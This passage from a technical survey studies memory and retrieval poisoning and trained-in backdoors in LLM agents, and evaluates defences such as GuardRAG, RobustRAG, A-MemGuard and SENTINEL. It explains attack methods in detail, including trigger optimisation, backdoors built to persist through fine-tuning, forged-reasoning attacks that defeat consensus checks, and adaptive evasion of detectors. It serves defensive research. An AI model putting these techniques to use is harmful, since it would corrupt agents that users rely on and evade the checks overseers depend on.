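*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It sets the clustering distance separately for each query, using the largest gap in the passages' distances to their nearest neighbours. Among clusters of at least three passages, it removes the one that best combines size, compactness and closeness to the query.

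GuardRAG has been tested against gradient-optimised text, but only in the stored passages. One test used passages optimised with a HotFlip-style search, and another used POISONCRAFT, which adds a GCG-style suffix. Averaged over six language models, attack success with the defence was 6% to 16% for the HotFlip-style passages on three datasets and 2% to 5% for POISONCRAFT. The geometry was consistent, with the poisoned passages closer to one another than to the genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases.

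Correct passages can also form tight clusters. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the harmless passages and answer accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this damage, because the step that removes near-duplicates left one copy in place.

### Why a trigger could escape both

These two defences depend heavily on how many entries the attacker plants. MemPoison plants a single record, which can't form a group. In the AgentPoison experiments, the attack on the health-record agent planted two, below GuardRAG's minimum of three. CoordGuard can link two records, but it needs other pairs to compare them with.

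Too many poisoned records could also be a problem. Five retrieved passages make ten pairs. If three passages are poisoned, three pairs consist entirely of poison, and the median pair includes a genuine passage. If four are poisoned, six pairs consist entirely of poison, so the median pair is itself poisoned and the other poisoned pairs no longer stand out clearly. If all five are poisoned, no genuine passage is left for comparison. CoordGuard's main experiments poisoned at most three of the five passages, but AgentPoison is designed to fill the whole list with poisoned passages.

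GuardRAG's wider search helps only if it reaches genuine records. The driving agent's 20 poisoned entries could fill all ten places. GuardRAG might then remove one compact cluster and leave other poisoned records, or remove everything, which would stop the attack but leave the agent without examples. Neither paper reports an experiment with AgentPoison's triggers, which would settle this.

### Isolate, then aggregate

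Consensus defences compare what the records lead the model to say or do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which runs the model separately on each retrieved passage and then aggregates the answers, instead of putting all the passages into one prompt. One poisoned passage can corrupt only its own answer, which the other answers can outweigh.

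Suppose an agent retrieves five records about a pedestrian at the kerb. Four lead it to slow down and one leads it to stop suddenly. If the agent makes a separate decision from each record and then takes a vote, it slows down, however persuasive the fifth record is. This works if most of the retrieved records are genuine and the genuine ones broadly agree.

Li and colleagues measured how attack success changes as this premise weakens, using a simple version of RobustRAG in which the most common answer wins. The attack succeeded on 22.8% of questions when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, 51.9% when two were, and 59.1% when three were. Two poisoned passages can win despite being a minority because they support the same answer, while the three genuine passages may suggest three different answers or none.

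GuardRAG's comparison shows a similar pattern with ten retrieved candidates. The table gives attack success with Llama-2-13B.

| Dataset | Poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3 | 74% | 33% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 77% | 62% |
| Natural Questions | 3 | 68% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 80% | 76% |
| MS MARCO | 3 | 72% | 20% |
| MS MARCO | 5 | 87% | 72% |

AgentPoison is harder to defend against by voting, because all the retrieved records were poisoned for 81% of triggered queries on average. On those queries, each isolated run of the model would see a poisoned example, and the vote might be unanimous for the attacker's action. Isolation could still help on the remaining queries, where the agent retrieves a mix of poisoned and clean records.

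### Comparing lines of reasoning

A-MemGuard checks the records an agent retrieves from memory against one another. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the agent produces a separate line of reasoning from each record, and the defence scores how far each line departs from the rest and discards records whose reasoning deviates from the consensus. Comparing the reasoning can catch a record that looks harmless on its own but leads to an unusual plan. The defence also stores the rejected reasoning as "lessons" in a second memory, which the agent consults to correct later actions.

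Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced *A-MemGuard* in 2025 and reported that it cut attack success by more than 95% with little loss of ordinary performance. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced AgentPoison's success on StrategyQA from 60.0% to 7.0% with GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 80.0% to 62.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and chose how to set up the comparison, so their figures need the same caution as the original ones.

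A-MemGuard's successes seem to contradict the objection that AgentPoison fills the whole list of retrieved records. On StrategyQA with GPT-5.4-mini, Liu and colleagues report 100% retrieval success without a defence and 5.0% with A-MemGuard. If every retrieved record had been poisoned, the lines of reasoning drawn from them should mostly have agreed. Perhaps the records led to different harmful answers, or the test counted a retrieval as successful when only some of the records were poisoned. The paper doesn't report enough to tell.

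In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested A-MemGuard against an attack that uses neither gradients nor a trigger phrase. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries to an agent whose memory is shared between users, and the agent itself stores the poisoned records. Each record links one patient or product to another, so that later questions about the first lead to actions on the second. On the MIMIC-III hospital data, A-MemGuard detected 75.6% of the poisoned records that the agent retrieved, with a false positive rate of 44.9%.

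At that rate, an agent that retrieves four genuine records would lose almost two of them on an ordinary query. Genuine past cases can support different plans, so disagreement is a weak sign of poisoning. The check still helps somewhat during an attack. If two of four records are poisoned, it would leave about 0.5 poisoned and 1.1 genuine records on average, reducing the poisoned share from 50% to 31%. Whether this is enough depends on how readily the model follows a single bad example.

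An attacker can also turn the consensus against the defence. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, present FARMA, an attack that, like MAFIA, needs no gradients. It plants forged records of the agent's own past reasoning, such as a record that an earlier step has already completed a safety check. The attacker then adds more records that cite the forged ones as precedent. This makes the forged reasoning more likely to be retrieved and puts it in the majority, so A-MemGuard treats genuine reasoning as the deviation. FARMA succeeded in up to 100% of trials against undefended agents and also defeated A-MemGuard.

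### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result. For a simple vote, the proof is short. Suppose the leading answer would get $n_1$ votes from a clean memory and the runner-up $n_2$. An attacker who replaces $m$ of the retrieved records can take at most $m$ votes from the leader and give at most $m$ to the runner-up. The leader therefore still wins if

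$$n_1-m>n_2+m,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m<\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

If all five retrieved records would support the same action when clean, the vote still selects that action after two are replaced with poisoned ones, but replacing just one can overturn a three-to-two vote. The proof does not depend on how the attacker computed the poison, so it also covers adaptive attacks. However, the guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records among those retrieved, whereas published poison rates describe the whole memory.

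The formula shows how long the list would have to be if the agent retrieved every planted entry. Each case below assumes that all the clean records would agree.

| Attack | Planted entries | Shortest list that guarantees the vote |
|---|---|---|
| MemPoison | 1 | 3 |
| AgentPoison, health records | 2 | 5 |
| AgentPoison, question answering | 4 | 9 |
| AgentPoison, driving | 20 | 41 |

A list of three or five records is practical if the memory holds enough similar cases. A list of 41 would need 41 separate runs of the model, and that many past situations would rarely all support the same manoeuvre. An attacker who can plant 20 entries can probably plant more, but the number of relevant genuine records is fixed.

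Isolation also lowers ordinary accuracy, because some questions need information from several passages at once. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the RobustRAG vote answered 21.6% of clean questions correctly, compared with 32.8% for the undefended system. Attacks succeeded on 51.2% of exposed questions, only slightly below the 57.6% without a defence. Li and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the proof, because most of these attacks fell outside its conditions. A defence with a proof can therefore do worse on a particular benchmark than one without.

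CoordGuard offers another kind of guarantee, which limits false alarms. The defender computes the suspicion score $A$ for $n$ clean queries, then for each new query $q$ calculates

$$p(q)=\frac{1+\#\{j:A_j\ge A(q)\}}{n+1}$$

where $A_j$ is the score of the $j$-th clean query. The defence intervenes if $p(q)\le\alpha$. If new clean queries come from the same distribution as the calibration set, it will intervene on at most a share $\alpha$ of them on average. With 500 calibration queries and $\alpha=0.10$, Li and colleagues measured 9.6%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. It also promises nothing about attacks, which still succeeded on 32.5% of exposed questions at this setting. When users start asking about new topics, the defender has to calibrate again.

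### Screening at writing and retrieval

The defences above act once poisoned entries are in memory. A system can also screen each entry before storing it, which prevents false records from building up and supporting one another. SENTINEL, the defence that Karamchandani and colleagues propose against FARMA, screens entries before storage and also checks records at retrieval. It first runs lightweight checks for forbidden keywords, untrusted sources and risky patterns. Its Reasoning Guard then combines five signs of forged reasoning into one score.

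The source check is weak on its own because an attacker who can write to the memory may also be able to forge a record's origin label. FARMA marks its records as verified output from the agent, so they pass the check. The Reasoning Guard provides most of the protection. SENTINEL cut FARMA's success to as little as 0%, flagged none of 326 harmless records, and added less than a millisecond of delay per write.

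No false alarms in 326 records is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, which would mean over 200 false alarms in a memory of 23,000 records. The guard is also designed for one kind of forgery, entries containing a false claim that a check has already taken place. The driving agent's poisoned entries were genuine experiences with a trigger added, so they would not need such a claim.

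General-purpose auditors give less protection. Chen, Gao and colleagues used them to screen individual records from two attacks, MAFIA and the older MINJA, and tested each auditor on 60 harmless records.

| Auditor | MAFIA detected | MINJA detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a general prompt | 0% | 68.9% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.3% | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 31.7% |
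| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Auditors that detect more of MAFIA's records also raise more false alarms, so those with high detection rates are mostly flagging everything. The language model flags instructions like those in MINJA's records, but MAFIA states its false link as a short fact. A language model given a rule for the format of these facts caught every variant, but it also flagged every genuine record that merged two entries. The text alone may not show whether such a record is true, so the system would have to check the claim against the hospital's database or require proof of who wrote it.

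### Adaptive attacks

An attacker who knows the defence can add its score to the search and look for poison that passes. The table shows how far each defence has been tested against this kind of attack. CoordGuard's figures are for the mode that always removes a group. GuardRAG's two figures come from separate tests on the same dataset and model.

| Defence | Adaptive test | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adaptive |
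|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | None | 0–4% | – |
| CoordGuard | Attacker picks passages with low suspicion scores | 18.0% | 21.9% |
| GuardRAG | Attacker picks passages using the defence's feedback | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| A-MemGuard | FARMA makes the poison the majority | – | Defeated |
| SENTINEL | None with full knowledge of the defence | As low as 0% | – |

Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker could optimise records to remain stable under DREAM's noise, but argue that this would require much more access than current attacks assume. That seems doubtful, because their score uses only a record's embedding, the memory's average and random noise. AgentPoison's attacker already has white-box access to an encoder and uses cluster centres of the genuine records, from which the average is easy to estimate.

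CoordGuard resisted an adaptive attack fairly well, but the attack could only choose among passages that a language model had already written. Li and colleagues leave optimisation against the complete system outside their scope. Stricter thresholds preserve more clean accuracy but were easier to evade. At the strictest setting, the adaptive attack cut the defence's intervention rate on attacked queries from 33% to 13% and reached a 50.5% success rate.

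Jiao and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which the attacker generated 15 candidate passages and used the defence's feedback to choose five that were less concentrated. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the retrieved poisoned passages, compared with 99% when the attacker only split them into two groups. Without the defence, the dispersed passages still succeeded 77% of the time, so dispersal barely weakened the attack. An attacker whose phrase must work in many queries may have less freedom to spread out, since AgentPoison's retrieval success dropped without its compactness loss.

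Results from other areas of language-model security are a reason to distrust low attack success rates when the attacks weren't tuned to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Agent memory may differ, because an attack has to work against the retriever, the defence and the language model at once. A fair test would add each defence's score to AgentPoison's objective, allow the attacker as many model runs as the original search, and report how much retrieval success the attacker gives up to avoid detection.

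## Triggers planted through training, and scanners that look for them

An attacker who can't write to an agent's memory may still be able to influence its models' training. Poisoned training examples put the backdoor in the weights, so the agent misbehaves even with a clean memory. The attacker still needs a trigger, which a gradient search can find, although a rare word chosen by hand often works too.

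### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights $\theta$ to lower its total loss on a set of examples. If an attacker adds poisoned examples, the total becomes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}L(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{(x',y^*)\in D_p}L(f_\theta(x'),y^*)$$

Here $D$ holds the clean examples, $D_p$ holds the poisoned ones, $y^*$ is the attacker's chosen output and $\lambda$ is the weight on the poisoned examples. The poisoned inputs resemble the clean ones apart from the trigger, so the easiest way to lower both sums is to make the output depend on the trigger.

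Suppose a simple classifier gives each word a number, adds the numbers up and calls a film review positive if the total is above zero. A negative review totals −3. The attacker adds a meaningless word to several such reviews and labels them positive. Training can then raise that word's number above 3 without changing the other words' numbers, because no clean review contains the new word. Many attacks use rare tokens because clean examples would counteract a common one. If the attacker used "film", for example, clean negative reviews would keep pulling its number back down.

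A gradient search looks for a word whose number is already high. A word that starts at 2 has to rise by only a little over 1, which should take fewer poisoned examples. Training puts similar pressure on large models, although they do more than add up numbers.

The backdoor may share parts of the model with normal language processing, so a defender may not be able to cut it out separately. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters and triggers that switch the output to another language. The models formed a representation of the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Many of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that responded to the trigger also process ordinary text in the output language.

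### One trigger for a batch of prompts

*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger search called gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning. The attacker can add examples to the training data and obtain losses and gradients from the victim model, but doesn't control the training process.

Each prompt consists of an instruction $I$ and a query $x_i$, with the trigger $\delta$ at the end. Over a batch of $N$ prompts, the attacker solves

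$$\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(I,\ x_i\oplus\delta),\ y_T\big)$$

where $y_T$ is the target response. The search itself is close to GCG, but the trigger is only one or two tokens long, so gradients mainly save time. For a one-token trigger, testing the whole vocabulary would be slow on a large model but possible.

The attacker then appends the trigger to 40 of the 4,000 training examples, a poison rate of 1%. Qiang and colleagues state that the labels stay unchanged, so the trigger presumably goes into examples that already have the target label. The words in those reviews largely predict the label without the trigger, so training tends to link the trigger to the label less strongly. A head start may therefore matter more here than in an attack that changes labels.

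They tested the attack on four models, using film reviews, requests to a voice assistant and school mathematics. For SST-2, one of the review datasets, the target response was "positive". The table shows how many negative reviews each model still labelled correctly with the trigger present, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model | Clean training | Rare token chosen by hand | Word suggested by ChatGPT | Optimised word |
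|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7b | 96.5% | 3.1% | 56.6% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2-13b | 96.1% | 17.3% | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5-3b | 94.5% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5-11b | 96.1% | 96.1% | 98.9% | 7.5% |

On the Flan-T5 models, the attack succeeded only with an optimised trigger. On LLaMA2-7b, the rare token worked better than the optimised trigger. The word suggested by ChatGPT also slightly outperformed the optimised trigger on both LLaMA models when the task was to sort voice-assistant requests by topic. Qiang and colleagues' claim that their attack causes the largest drops in performance is therefore true only for some models and tasks.

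Their main measure, the percentage fall in accuracy, also counts errors that have nothing to do with the target. An attack that made Flan-T5-11b call every review positive would lower its accuracy by about 48.5%. The optimised word lowered it by 54.6%, because the model also got 19% of positive reviews wrong.

The trigger for LLaMA2-13b came from a search on the 7b model, so an attacker could use a smaller model from the same family as a surrogate. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed nearly as well as clean ones. The largest drop was on negative SST-2 reviews with Flan-T5-3b, from 94.5% to 88.9%.

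The search looks for a word that pushes the model towards the target before any poisoning. The paper doesn't report how well that word works on a model fine-tuned only on clean data, which is an important control. If the word works nearly as well on that model, it is largely an adversarial example, and the 40 poisoned examples add little.

Qiang and colleagues then raised the number of poisoned examples to 60 and tested three defences on SST-2. Putting two clean examples in the prompt brought accuracy on negative reviews back to 92.1% for LLaMA2-13b, but only to 42.1% for LLaMA2-7b and about 7% for the Flan-T5 models. ONION, a filter that deletes words which raise perplexity, brought this accuracy to 93.0% for LLaMA2-13b and to around 50% for the others. Further fine-tuning on clean data worked best, bringing accuracy to between 95.7% and 98.0% on all four models.

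### Making the backdoor outlast fine-tuning

Fine-tuning was the most effective defence in those tests, and many users fine-tune the models they download anyway, so they may apply it without suspecting a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack that planted backdoors in deeper layers because fine-tuning mostly changes the top ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger that makes clean training reinforce the backdoor.

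Let $L_c$ be the loss on the clean task and $L_b$ the loss on the backdoor. One small step of clean fine-tuning moves the weights by $-\epsilon\nabla L_c$, which changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$-\epsilon\,\nabla L_b\cdot\nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the backdoor loss also falls. With gradients of length 1 and a step of 0.1, a cosine similarity of 0.6 lowers the backdoor loss by 0.06, while a similarity of −0.5 raises it by 0.05.

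P-Trojan therefore searches for the trigger $\tau$ that gives the highest cosine similarity:

$$\max_\tau\ \frac{G_b\cdot G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

Here $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the average gradients of the two losses with respect to the token vectors in the model's last layer. Cui and colleagues use only these gradients because the full gradient has one number for every parameter in the model. The search swaps tokens as GCG does, but its score is computed from gradients, so shortlisting tokens requires taking the gradient of a gradient. Once the search finds a trigger, the attacker fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned examples and publishes the model.

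In one test, a trigger made of rare tokens had a similarity of 0.20, and its success fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues conclude that the rare-token backdoor conflicts with the clean task. But a similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the simple argument above, clean training should have strengthened that backdoor too.

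The paper's own bound suggests why it might not. If $\Delta$ is the largest total change in the weights, the backdoor loss after fine-tuning is at most

$$L_b+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\Delta G\cos(G_b,G_c)$$

where $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are positive constants. The bound rules out a rise in the loss only if the cosine is at least $\beta\Delta/(2\upsilon G)$, a limit that grows with the amount of fine-tuning. Even perfectly aligned gradients offer no guarantee against a very large change in the weights. The search also measures alignment before the attacker plants the backdoor, and the gradients may point elsewhere afterwards.

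The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor on SST-2 with a refusal as the target response. They then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data, followed by mathematics and code. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that produced the refusal at each stage.

| Model | How the trigger was chosen | At release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and code |
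|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Search on the ordinary loss | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Search on the ordinary loss | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The middle row for each model is the most informative comparison, because its trigger was also optimised, with a loss much like the one Qiang and colleagues used, and had the same length. Optimising for the target response made the backdoor easy to plant, but it lasted only with the alignment objective. BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, kept nearly all of its initial success on these two models without that objective, although its initial success was only about 50%.

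P-Trojan also survived when Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two stages, and when they planted it in a mathematics task instead. The last column comes from runs that mixed 2,000 clean SST-2 examples into the mathematics and code training. Without those examples, the backdoor's success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67% and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 81%, so users who mix in old examples to preserve a model's skills may also help preserve the backdoor.

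The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and 40% of the training examples were poisoned. An attacker who publishes a finished model can poison that much of the data, but one who slips examples into somebody else's dataset probably can't. After the mathematics and code training, the P-Trojan version of Qwen2.5-1.5B also performed visibly worse, solving 41% of mathematics problems compared with 59% for the clean model. BadActs, a detector that examines a model's internal activations, caught 99% of triggered inputs with a false positive rate of 10%. If one input in 1,000 contained the trigger, only about 1% of the detector's alarms would be correct.

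### Triggers written by a language model

Gradients helped in some of the training experiments, but *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can do without them. A language model proposes a natural phrase for a given topic and writes poisoned examples that contain it. It then reviews each example, revises awkward ones up to three times and discards those that still look wrong. The program also runs the fine-tuning. In one task, the poisoned model recommends one restaurant chain whenever a query mentions the kind of food the chain sells.

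Li and colleagues mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mix. In the recommendation task, AutoBackdoor succeeded 94% to 96% of the time with 200 poisoned examples, while handmade triggers succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. In a second task, which planted a false claim about a company, AutoBackdoor's success rate on Qwen-2.5-7B was 63%, lower than that of every handmade trigger (69% to 90%).

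The attack also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't give users access to gradients. With 200 poisoned examples it succeeded 99.9% of the time on GPT-4o, and with 10 it reached 47% on GPT-4o-mini. A complete run on an open model took about 21 minutes on one graphics card.

AutoBackdoor's main advantage is that its examples look natural. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged 5% to 8% of its poisoned prompts but nearly all prompts that contained rare tokens. The comparison somewhat favours AutoBackdoor, because its pipeline uses a related model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out awkward examples before the judge sees them. The results give little support to Li and colleagues' claim that these backdoors are also harder to remove. Across four removal methods, success rates remained at 69% to 93% for AutoBackdoor and 64% to 96% for the handmade triggers.

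A natural trigger has the same drawback for the attacker as the false record about trams, because enough ordinary questions about restaurants would reveal the bias.

Nobody has compared AutoBackdoor with a gradient search under the same conditions. The separate results suggest that gradients are unnecessary when the attacker can add a few hundred examples and choose their outputs. Gradients seem more useful when the attacker has only a few examples, can't change the labels or wants the backdoor to survive later training.

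### Backdoors trained into agents and retrievers

The first attacks of this kind on LLM agents date from 2024. BadAgent fine-tuned the agent's language model on poisoned examples of agent tasks. *Watch Out for Your Agents*, from the same year, showed that a trained backdoor can change an intermediate step while the final answer stays correct. A test that scores only final answers would miss such a backdoor even when the trigger is present.

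An attacker can also train a backdoor into the retriever. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents VenomRACG, an attack on assistants that look up code samples before writing a program. It trains the retriever to link a common word in the query to a rare identifier, such as a variable name, in the code. In each poisoned training pair, the attacker inserts the identifier where it changes the code's embedding most. This makes the code match the query less well by meaning, which pushes the retriever to learn a direct link between the word and the identifier. The attacker chooses the identifier using word counts rather than a gradient search, favouring identifiers that are common in vulnerable code but rare elsewhere.

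The attacker must then plant vulnerable code containing the identifier. Li and colleagues planted about 11 of the 22,000 samples in the knowledge base, or less than 0.05%. The retriever placed vulnerable code among its top five results for 51.3% of the targeted queries, and more than 40% of the programs written for those queries were vulnerable. An older attack, BadCode, got its code into the top five only about 1% of the time.

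Some retriever backdoors need no planted records. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, consider a victim who downloads a retriever and uses it on a collection that the attacker can't change. In one version, the trigger makes the retriever return irrelevant passages in place of the evidence. The agent searches several times with a new query each time, but the system adds the user's original question, which contains the trigger, to every query. Across two retrievers and two datasets, the trigger lowered the agent's answer score (F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer) by 19 to 31 points. Without the trigger, the score changed by less than two points. An audit of this agent's records would find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is entirely in the retriever's weights.

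### Finding poisoned examples by their activations

A defender who has the training data can look for examples that the model processes unusually. The model may label both a positive review and a negative review containing the trigger as "positive", but for different reasons, and its internal activations often reflect the difference.

Activation clustering uses this in four steps:

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations in its last hidden layer for every example.
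2. The defender sorts the examples by label and compresses each list of activations to a few numbers.
3. A clustering method such as k-means splits the examples with each label into two groups.
4. If one group is unusually small and compact, the defender inspects or removes it and trains the model again.

The k-means split may fail when poisoned examples are rare. Suppose the clean activations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance $d$ from the rest. Separating the poisoned group reduces the average squared distance within groups by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$, while cutting the clean examples in half reduces it by about $0.64\sigma^2$. K-means is designed to find the larger reduction, so at a poison rate of 20% it isolates the poison once $d$ exceeds about $2\sigma$,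 but at 1% $d$ has to be about $8\sigma$.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, scores every example instead of forming groups. The defender takes the activations $h_i$ of all examples with one label, subtracts their mean $\bar h$ and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each example's score is

$$\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. With 1% poison at a distance of $10\sigma$, the variance in the direction of the poison is about $2\sigma^2$, twice that in any other direction, so $v$ points towards the poison. A poisoned example then scores about $98\sigma^2$ and a typical clean one about $\sigma^2$. With 0.1% poison, the variance in that direction is only $1.1\sigma^2$. Real activations vary more in some directions than others, so $v$ could easily point in a direction unrelated to the poison.

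Both methods need the poisoned examples. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have them, but can run similar checks on inputs while the model is in use. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features fire reliably on triggered prompts. These features are good detectors, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers on a model's activations that separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly in models with known backdoors. These checks may catch a backdoor as it activates, but they give no warning before someone uses the trigger.

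### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the model. The defender takes ordinary inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, guesses a target output $y$ and searches for

$$\min_\delta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i\oplus\delta),\ y\big)$$

The defender repeats this for every possible target and looks for one that a short phrase produces unusually easily. Training the model further on inputs that contain that phrase, paired with correct outputs, should then weaken the backdoor.

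This is the same objective that Qiang and colleagues use to find a trigger, applied to a suspect model. Such searches also succeed on clean models, as Wallace and colleagues showed with their universal triggers, so a defender who finds a powerful phrase has to show that it is more powerful than those the same search would find on a clean model. The search is also harder for language models because they have countless possible outputs and the defender doesn't know which one to search for.

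Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replace the gradient search with a language model. They argue that gradient descent doesn't suit text, although HotFlip and its successors use gradients on text successfully. Their defender has the poisoned training set and proceeds in three stages:

1. The defender trains a model on the data and finds the 5% of examples whose confidence changes most early in training. The most common label among them is the suspected target.
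2. Llama-3.3-70B reads examples with that label and proposes a pattern that might be the trigger. It adds the pattern to examples with other labels, learns from the victim model's loss how well this worked, and tries again.
3. The defender adds the suspected trigger to the whole dataset, keeps the recorded labels, and trains on these examples together with the originals.

As printed, the reward is the loss towards the target label, and the method maximises it. Doing so would select the worst triggers, so the intended reward is presumably the negative loss.

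BadLLM-TG claims in its abstract to cut attack success by 76.2% on average. Its table shows a larger drop, from 93.3% to 14.3% (79 points, or 85% in relative terms). The next best defence reduced attack success to 28.0%. Average accuracy on clean inputs fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but in one case it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%.

The averages cover four kinds of trigger, including whole sentences and writing styles. Simpler defences sometimes did better than BadLLM-TG against rare-word triggers, the kind closest to those found by gradient search. On a hate-speech dataset, ONION cut the success rate of these triggers to 8.6%, compared with 18.5% for BadLLM-TG. All these results come from BERT-base, a small classifier, with 20% of the training data poisoned, so they don't show that BadLLM-TG would find a trigger in an agent's language model when only 1% of the data is poisoned.

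### Triggers that leak from the model

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise training examples. The scanner samples text from a suspect model to extract poisoned training examples it has memorised. It looks for strings that recur in the samples, then ranks them by how they affect the model's outputs and attention. It doesn't need the training data or a guess at the target.

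*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) with fixed target outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, which could still be as high as 21%.

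The method suits fixed phrases better than triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A trigger from a gradient search is a fixed string, so it might leak more easily, but an attack with only 40 poisoned examples gives the model few chances to memorise it.

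An attacker who controls training can also weaken the signals that several of these detectors rely on, as Xu and colleagues found for retrievers.

### Why a scan of the weights can't find AgentPoison

AgentPoison changes only the agent's memory, from $D$ to $D'$. The weights $\theta$ of the language model and the retriever stay the same, so any scanner that examines only those weights gives the same result, $S(\theta)$, before and after the attack. Its detection rate therefore equals its false positive rate, however good it is at finding backdoors in weights.

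Trigger inversion on the retriever has the same problem. A defender could search for a phrase that moves every query into one remote region of the embedding space, and would probably find one. But AgentPoison found such phrases for ordinary public encoders, so finding one would reveal a weakness in the encoder without showing that anyone had used it.

A useful scan has to include the records in the agent's memory. The defender could run the agent with those records and search for phrases that make unrelated queries retrieve the same few records. This would take a lot of computation, and genuine records that are close to many queries could cause false alarms.

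Looking for recurring strings, as Microsoft's scanner does in sampled text, would take much less computation. The driving agent's 20 poisoned keys all contain the same six-token trigger, so a program could list phrases that appear in several otherwise unrelated records. But road descriptions share many stock phrases, and the defender would need a clean copy of the data to tell these apart from a trigger. The method would also miss MemPoison, which plants a single entry and so leaves no repeated string.

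## What the attacker needs, and what has been seen in practice

A backdoor in an agent's memory causes harm only if four things happen. The attacker's record must get into the memory, the trigger must get into a later query, the retriever must return the record for that query, and the agent must act on it. The probability of harm is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\Pr(W)\cdot\Pr(T\mid W)\cdot\Pr(R\mid W,T)\cdot\Pr(A\mid W,T,R)$$

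Here $W$ is the write, $T$ the arrival of the trigger, $R$ the retrieval and $A$ the action. AgentPoison's success rates cover only the last two factors, because Chen and colleagues themselves placed the records in memory and the trigger in the queries. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planting the record and a 10% chance of getting the trigger into the query that matters, AgentPoison's average end-to-end rate of 63% falls to about 3%. That may still be worthwhile for someone who can try repeatedly or target many agents.

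### Getting a record into the memory

AgentPoison requires the attacker to write directly to an agent's memory. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that attackers often can't do this. Their objection is strongest when the agent writes its own memory.

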